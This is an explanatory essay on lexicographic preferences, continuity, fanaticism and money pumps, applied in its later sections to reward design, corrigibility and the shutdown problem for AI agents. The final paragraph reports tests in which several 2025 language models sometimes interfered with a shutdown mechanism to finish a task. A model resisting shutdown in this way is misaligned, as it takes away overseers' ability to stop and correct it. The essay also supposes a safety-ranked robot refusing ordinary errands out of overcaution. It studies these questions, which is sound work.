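X creates 1 life with probability ½, 3 with probability ¼, 7 with probability ⅛, and so on. It has the same probabilities as W but one life fewer in each outcome, so W is better than X. For the same reason, W is better than Y. By Separability, W here and W in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there. But the two pairs always create the same total number of lives, so they are equally good. This is a contradiction, so one of the assumptions must be false. Russell finds that restricted versions of Separability can still support fanaticism, and he leaves open whether fanaticism is true.

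The St Petersburg gamble also shows that unbounded utility can conflict with continuity. It pays 2 units of utility with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on, so each possible prize contributes 1 unit to the expected utility. Suppose the choice is between 1 unit for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of playing the gamble. The first 1,000,001 prizes contribute 1,000,001 units to the gamble's expected utility, and a millionth of that is more than 1. The remaining prizes only make the gamble better. The same argument works for a smaller chance if more prizes are counted, so any chance of playing, however small, is better than the sure unit.

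This is the lexi-optimist's pattern, with the gamble as the best outcome, 1 unit as the middling one and nothing as the worst. Beckstead and Thomas trace the point back at least to Kenneth Arrow in 1965. An expected utility maximiser with unbounded utility therefore satisfies continuity only if the axiom is limited to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as stated here. If the axiom also covers infinite lotteries, keeping it means accepting bounded utility and its drawbacks.

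The gamble violates another attractive principle, that a lottery can't be better than every one of its possible outcomes. Every prize is finite, and the gamble is better than any finite prize. Someone who has just played would always give up the winnings to play again.

A single infinitely good prize has a similar effect. Suppose a fanatic in Wilkinson's sense also thinks that living forever is better than any finite life. For any finite life and any chance p above zero, some longer finite life with probability p is better than the shorter life for certain. Living forever with probability p is at least as good as the longer life with probability p, so it is also better than the shorter life for certain. This holds however small p is, so the fanatic violates continuity. Beckstead and Thomas's proof of this doesn't assume expected utility theory, only transitivity and the principle that an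 option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

In a 1714 letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea. This approach could avoid fanaticism without limiting how good anything can be.

Smith argues that people with limited time and computing power can't be expected to distinguish a probability of exactly zero from one that is very close to it. Wilkinson replies that if a rule for probability zero must allow for errors of size ε, so must a rule for probability ε. Repeating this argument would let us ignore probabilities of 2ε, 3ε and eventually 1.

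The threshold is also hard to set. Bostrom points out that a threshold high enough to exclude infinite worlds would also require us to ignore the risk of a meltdown at any particular nuclear reactor, because we should consider an infinite world more likely than such a meltdown.

Kowalczyk argues against discounting small probabilities by comparing each person's chance of rescue. Suppose a rescuer can either head for a small island with n people, which the boat is certain to reach, or try to reach a large island with m people, with probability p of success. Nobody knows who is on which island, and every arrangement is equally likely. Each person's chance of rescue is n/(n + m) if the boat heads for the small island and pm/(n + m) if it heads for the large one. If pm is greater than n, heading for the large island gives everyone a better chance, so it seems the better choice. Who is on which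 island shouldn't matter, so it is also the better choice when we know where each person is. The argument applies however small p is, provided that m is large enough.

The argument doesn't require anyone to weigh a large benefit against a small probability for themselves, since each person gets a higher chance of survival. Kowalczyk notes that the argument is even compatible with a view that gives lexical priority to the worst possible levels of welfare. That view violates continuity in the same way as lexi-pessimism, but it has the same implications as fanaticism about rescues.

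Discounting also breaks continuity, although it makes no prize infinitely valuable. Suppose an agent maximises expected value but ignores every outcome with a probability below one in a million. Let A be a ticket with exactly a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million units, B one unit for certain, and C nothing. The chance is just large enough to count, so A is worth 10 units and the agent prefers A to B. For any p below 1, the mixture ApC gives the prize with a probability below one in a million, so the mixture is worth nothing. The agent therefore prefers B to every such mixture, as a lexi-pessimist would.

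Ignoring outcomes at the threshold as well doesn't fix this. The ticket is then worthless, but mixing it with any chance of getting the prize for certain, however small, raises the overall probability of winning it above one in a million. This makes the mixture worth more than 10 units, so the agent prefers every such mixture to one unit for certain, as a lexi-optimist would.

### Which violation does the damage?

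The discounting agent can't defend itself as the candy lover does, by saying that some differences in value are infinite, because its prize is worth exactly 10 million times the sure unit. Suppose it holds a ticket whose chance of winning is one part in a billion short of the threshold, and an exploiter offers to raise the chance to exactly one in a million for 5 units. The agent pays, although the increase is worth only a hundred-millionth of a unit in expectation. It would pay the same if the gap were a billion times smaller. This is Gustafsson's pump for the lexi-pessimist, and it looks more convincing here because the stakes are finite.

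But the agent still gets a slightly better chance in return for what it pays. To guarantee a loss, the exploiter has to use the agent's violation of independence. The agent prefers the ticket (A) to one unit for certain. If each is instead offered with a 50% chance, and nothing otherwise, the preference reverses, because the ticket's chance of winning falls to one in two million while a 50% chance of the unit is still worth half a unit.

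This opens the agent to the money pump for independence, with ignored probabilities treated as zero and the threshold itself still counting:

1. The agent will get one unit if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails.
2. The exploiter announces that, after heads, the agent can exchange the unit for the ticket. The agent would accept, since the ticket would then be worth 10 units.
3. Before the toss, the overall chance of the prize is only one in two million, so the agent expects this exchange to cost it the unit and bring nothing.
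4. The agent therefore pays 0.1 units before the toss to cancel the later offer.

However the coin lands, it is 0.1 units worse off than if it had refused both offers.

Kosonen singled out this pump. Another reason to focus on independence is that a version of discounting can satisfy continuity and still be exploited by this pump.

Such a version comes from simplifying a proposal by Beckstead and Thomas. They point out that the usual rule of ignoring improbable outcomes breaks down when every outcome is improbable. If someone will get a random length of extra life between zero and one year, each exact length has probability zero, so the rule ignores them all. The result also depends on whether we count "ten happy years" as one outcome or as many slightly different ones. Their alternative, tail discounting, ignores the best and worst ends of a lottery, except to break ties. A payoff is in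 the upper tail if the chance of getting it or something better is below the threshold, and in the lower tail if the chance of getting it or something worse is below the threshold.

If we drop the tie-breaking, we can give no weight to a chance of winning a single prize when it is one in a million or less. Above that threshold, the weight can rise smoothly from zero, so there is no longer a jump. A lottery's value is then a real number that changes continuously with the mixture, which means these preferences satisfy continuity.

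If the agent gets a ticket with a two-in-a-million chance of the prize, it ignores the first one-in-a-million and counts the rest almost fully, so it values the ticket at about 10 units. Before the coin toss, the ticket's overall chance is one in a million, so the agent values it at nothing. The exploiter can therefore make the same offers as before and collect the same 0.1 units. Restoring the tie-breaker doesn't prevent this, and it brings back violations of continuity by giving the agent a second tier.

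Beckstead and Thomas don't recommend tail discounting. Close to the threshold, lowering a risk becomes infinitely more important than raising the expected value. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. Tail discounting is also hardly less fanatical. If the threshold is 0.00001, an agent who sees no limit to value will still give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize.

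The agent could escape the pump by continuing to use the probabilities it had before the toss. After heads, it would treat the ticket as having half its current chance of winning, ignore the ticket, and keep the unit. This is a form of resolute choice, and it makes a ticket's value depend on past coin tosses. It is also unclear how far back the agent should go. Almost any situation a person is in was extremely improbable at some earlier time, so someone who always used their earliest probabilities would ignore nearly everything that could happen to them.

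## 2023 to 2026: lexicographic goals in theories of artificial agents

Philosophers use money pumps to argue about which preferences are rational, but some writers on artificial intelligence use them to predict how advanced systems will behave. They argue that a sufficiently advanced system won't waste what it values, so it will behave as if it maximised a single utility function. If they are right, no such system can have lexicographic preferences, and there is little point in trying to build one that ranks safety above its tasks.

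### Dominated choices

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defended this view in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He claims that an agent who can't be viewed as maximising expected utility always uses dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. He supports the claim with a circular preference among pizza toppings, which violates transitivity, and a version of Allais's example, which violates independence. He gives no argument for continuity.

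Yudkowsky's example of a hospital administrator comes closest. The administrator has a fixed budget for saving the lives of 10-year-olds and 70-year-olds. Yudkowsky argues that if no exchange rate between the two explains the administrator's spending, the administrator could move the money around and save more people in one group without saving fewer in the other.

Suppose the administrator saves as many children as possible and considers older people only to break ties. He spends his last $1 million on saving one child when the money could have saved 1,000 older people. No alternative dominates this choice, because any change that saves more older people saves fewer children. In any one finite problem, his choices, like the candy lover's, fit some exchange rate (here, any rate above 1,000 older people to one child), but no single rate fits every budget he could face. So Yudkowsky's claim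 is false of this administrator if one utility function has to cover all problems.

Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument. Roughly, a rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some prior or is dominated by a rule that does. But the theorem assumes that the loss from each action in each state is a real number, so it can't show that losses have to be real numbers.

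A reply from 2023 denied that any theorem links expected utility to dominated strategies in the way the prediction needs. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes its axioms and does not concern exploitation. Money-pump arguments do concern exploitation, but they aren't theorems, because they depend on premises that one can reject. Gustafsson also uses them to argue that agents ought to satisfy the axioms, and a further argument is needed to show that advanced systems will.

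Even an agent who satisfies all of Savage's axioms may exchange an option for one that is certain to turn out worse. *Savage Without Monotonicity* finds a similar problem when an event with positive probability divides into infinitely many parts that each have probability zero.

The 2023 reply was aimed mainly at completeness. An agent with no preference between A and B can avoid the money pump for completeness by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If the agent has transitive strict preferences and some foresight, this policy never forces it to act against a preference. Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't show that such an agent must satisfy those axioms.

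The case against the prediction is simpler for continuity because it doesn't depend on this dispute. Even if the money pumps for the other three axioms were sound, a system could avoid all of them and still have lexicographic preferences. Each finite set of its decisions fits some utility function, but this doesn't help its designers, who have to specify a goal before they know what decisions it will face.

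### When one reward is not enough

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a numerical reward it receives after each action. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy specifies what to do in each state. According to the reward hypothesis, associated with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, we can express any goal as maximising the expected total of a single reward.

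Shakerinava and colleagues examine this hypothesis without assuming continuity. Their agent has preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are sequences of events. They assume completeness, transitivity, independence and memorylessness. Memorylessness means that an event either leaves the agent's ranking of everything that could follow it unchanged, or makes the agent indifferent to what follows, as when the event ends the run.

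If event e leaves the ranking unchanged, the utilities of sequences that begin with e represent the same preferences as the utilities of what comes after e. By Hausner's theorem, two sets of utilities for the same preferences can differ only by certain kinds of rescaling. So there must be a vector r(e) and a matrix Γ(e) such that

u(e followed by τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) · u(τ).

The vector gives a reward for each tier, and the matrix replaces the usual discount factor, the number that multiplies future rewards. The matrix can add a multiple of a higher tier to a lower one, but not the reverse. If continuity also holds, the vector and the matrix are ordinary numbers, and the formula describes a single reward.

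The paper also gives a simple condition under which a single reward cannot represent an agent's preferences. Suppose the agent considers one outcome so bad that it prefers every lottery without that outcome to any lottery with any chance of it. Shakerinava and colleagues call this axiom Safety First. If the agent also prefers one safe lottery to another, its preferences violate continuity and it needs at least two tiers.

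As with the candy lover, two tiers are enough if continuity holds among the safe lotteries. A disaster ends the run and has utility (−1, 0). Any other event e that doesn't end the run has a reward r(e) and a discount factor γ(e), and gives

u(e followed by τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) · r(e) + γ(e) · u₂(τ)).

The first entry, u₁(τ), is minus the probability of a later disaster, so 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the run stays safe. The agent therefore counts the reward for e only in runs that stay safe. A run that ends in disaster has utility (−1, 0), however much reward the agent earned beforehand.

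### A robot with a parcel

Suppose a delivery robot earns 4 units of reward for picking up a parcel. It can then cross a road and earn 6 more for a prompt delivery, with a 1 in 1,000 risk of injuring someone, or take a footbridge and earn 1 more for a late delivery, with no risk. There is no discounting.

We can work out the value of crossing from the end of the run. Prompt delivery is worth (0, 6), so the crossing is worth

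0.001 · (−1, 0) + 0.999 · (0, 6) = (−0.001, 5.994).

Adding the pickup gives a second entry of 0.999 · 4 + 5.994 = 9.99, so the whole run is worth (−0.001, 9.99). The run over the footbridge is worth (0, 5). The robot takes the footbridge because that run has the higher first entry. If the footbridge is closed and there are two equally risky crossings, the robot takes the one that leads to more reward.

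The robot could instead have a single reward that includes a penalty P for injuring someone. If the risk of injury is q, crossing is worth 10(1 − q) − qP, and the bridge is still worth 5. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the robot takes the bridge if P is above 4,990. At a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, P has to be above 4,999,990.

| Risk at the crossing | P = 10,000 | P = 1,000,000 | Two tiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
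| 1 in 1,000 | Bridge | Bridge | Bridge |
| 1 in 100,000 | Road | Bridge | Bridge |
| 1 in a million | Road | Road | Bridge |

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment. With finitely many states and actions, only finitely many policies always take the same action in the same state, so some finite penalty gives the same best policy as the two tiers. The robot needs two tiers only if its designer wants one reward that gives this ranking at every possible crossing.

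### Optimal policies without continuity

In an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, some policy is best from every starting state, never changes over time and never randomises. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this remains true with several tiers if each tier discounts the future.

The proof handles one tier at a time. In each state, we delete every action that isn't best on the first tier. All the remaining policies are equally good on that tier, so choosing among them by the second tier is an ordinary decision problem with fewer actions. We then delete the actions that aren't best on the second tier, and repeat this for each later tier.

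Another common approach is to maximise reward subject to a limit on risk, which can require randomising. Suppose a robot's risk of causing an injury must not exceed 5%. One job is safe and has a reward of 1 unit, and another has an expected reward of 10 units and a 10% risk of injury. The robot's best policy is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin, which gives a 5% risk and an average reward of 5.5 units. The best policy can also depend on where the robot starts. The paper attributes these problems to violations of both independence and continuity. Lexicographic preferences violate only continuity and have neither problem, so avoiding these problems doesn't require continuity.

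The theorem doesn't quite cover the paper's own safety reward, whose first tier has no discounting. Adding discounting would change the preferences. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a certain disaster 1,000 steps from now would count for less than an immediate 1 in 10,000 risk of the same disaster.

The gap seems easy to close when the goal is to avoid a disaster. If an agent always takes an action with the lowest achievable long-run risk, its risk within any finite number of steps never exceeds that minimum, so its long-run risk can't exceed it either.

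The same reasoning doesn't work if the first aim is to achieve something. Suppose a robot cares above all about delivering a parcel eventually, and earns a little for every step it waits at the depot. Waiting one more step doesn't reduce its chance of delivering eventually, so delivering later is always better. But never delivering is the worst policy of all, so no policy is best. The ranking of aims doesn't cause the problem, which also arises if delivery has a large finite value that doesn't shrink with time.

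### Shutdown before any task

The clearest proposal for a lexicographic safety aim concerns the shutdown problem, which is to design a system that shuts down when told to, doesn't try to prevent or cause the instruction, and otherwise does its work well. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that following the shutdown instruction should have priority over every task.

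They first assume that the system's preferences about shutting down and its preferences about the task are independent of each other. Its utility is then the sum of two values, one for shutting down or staying on and one for the task. They prove that the system can follow the instruction in every case only if the first value depends on what the human has asked for, so that the system gets a bonus for shutting down or staying on as told.

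The bonus has to be larger than anything the system could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth 10 units and the bonus is 25, the system obeys an instruction to shut down when it has two tasks left but not when it has three. Benavoli and colleagues point out that with no limit on the number of tasks, no finite bonus is always large enough. An infinite bonus would make all obedient options equally good, so the system would have no reason to do its tasks well. A two-tier ranking avoids both problems by comparing options first by whether they follow the instruction and using the value of the tasks only to break ties.

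This supports lexicographic preferences only if the tasks can add up to unlimited value. If the designer caps their total value at 1,000 units, a bonus of 1,001 outweighs them all. So "requires" in the paper's title is too strong.

The proof also assumes that each option either follows the instruction or doesn't. If options differ in the probability that the system will follow it, a lexicographic system will sacrifice any amount of useful work for a tiny increase in that probability, and might spend all its time checking whether it had misheard the instruction.

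Benavoli and colleagues raise a similar problem for vaguer rules. A robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is fairly clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. Other rules would need similar ways to reach a safe state.

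### Large weights and small errors

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a corrigible agent, meaning one that remains open to correction and shutdown. The agent has five aims: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Nayebi calls the design lexicographic, but it satisfies continuity because the agent's utility is a weighted sum of five scores, with larger weights on the more important aims.

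The gaps between the weights resemble the finite weight that reproduces a lexicographic agent's choices in a single problem. Suppose task scores lie between −B and B, and an irreversible effect of size c must outweigh any difference in task score. The weight on avoiding irreversible effects must then be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task, which is 200 times if B = 1 and c = 0.01. At a ratio of 201, an effect of size 0.005 can still be worth causing if it raises the task score by more than 1.005.

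Nayebi proves that, in a one-step game with a human who can switch the agent off, an agent with suitable weights defers, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. If the agent's learned utility or its planning is imperfect, the probability of failure is at most a constant times the size of the errors. These theorems are about a mathematical model, so they don't show that training a real system would produce such an agent.

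Errors are a more serious problem for truly lexicographic agents. If a system learns its safety scores from data, two equally safe actions will rarely get the same score. An error of one part in a billion then settles the choice, however much the actions differ in usefulness. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by assuming that human errors affect only the second tier. That assumption is more plausible for a shutdown instruction than for an estimate of risk.

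One possible remedy is to treat small differences on the first tier as ties. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that allows each aim some slack of this kind. But slack can make preferences cyclic. Suppose a robot ignores differences in risk of up to one percentage point:

| Route | Risk | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0% | 1 |
| B | 0.9% | 2 |
| C | 1.8% | 3 |

The robot prefers B to A and C to B because of the rewards, but it prefers A to C because their risks differ by more than one point. The money pump for cyclic preferences can therefore exploit this robot, but not one without slack.

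### Proposals for language models

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends hard or lexicographic constraints for aims such as privacy, legality and preventing severe harm. A system would first discard actions that violate a constraint that applies in the situation, then choose among the rest by how helpful they are. The paper's reason is that some benefits shouldn't count as compensation. For instance, an irreversible action shouldn't become acceptable merely because it would probably complete the user's task.

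Such a filter differs from a ranking by risk. If the filter allows any risk below one in a million, a system can accept a risk just under the limit for a small benefit, while a lexi-pessimist would take the safest action available. If the filter rules out every action, it doesn't by itself determine which one to take.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method for language models that uses a single reward. An unsafe answer gets zero however helpful it is, and a safe answer's reward rises with its helpfulness. This doesn't make safety lexicographically prior, even though unsafe answers always score lowest. For example, if a policy's answers score 0.9 when safe but are unsafe 1% of the time, its expected reward is 0.891, which is higher than that of a policy whose answers are always safe and score 0.5.

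Benavoli and colleagues also cite tests of whether language models allow themselves to be shut down. Several models from 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. Most models interfered more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over a user's messages. Giving an instruction formal priority therefore doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. The tests didn't involve models designed to have lexicographic preferences, so they don't show how such a system would behave.
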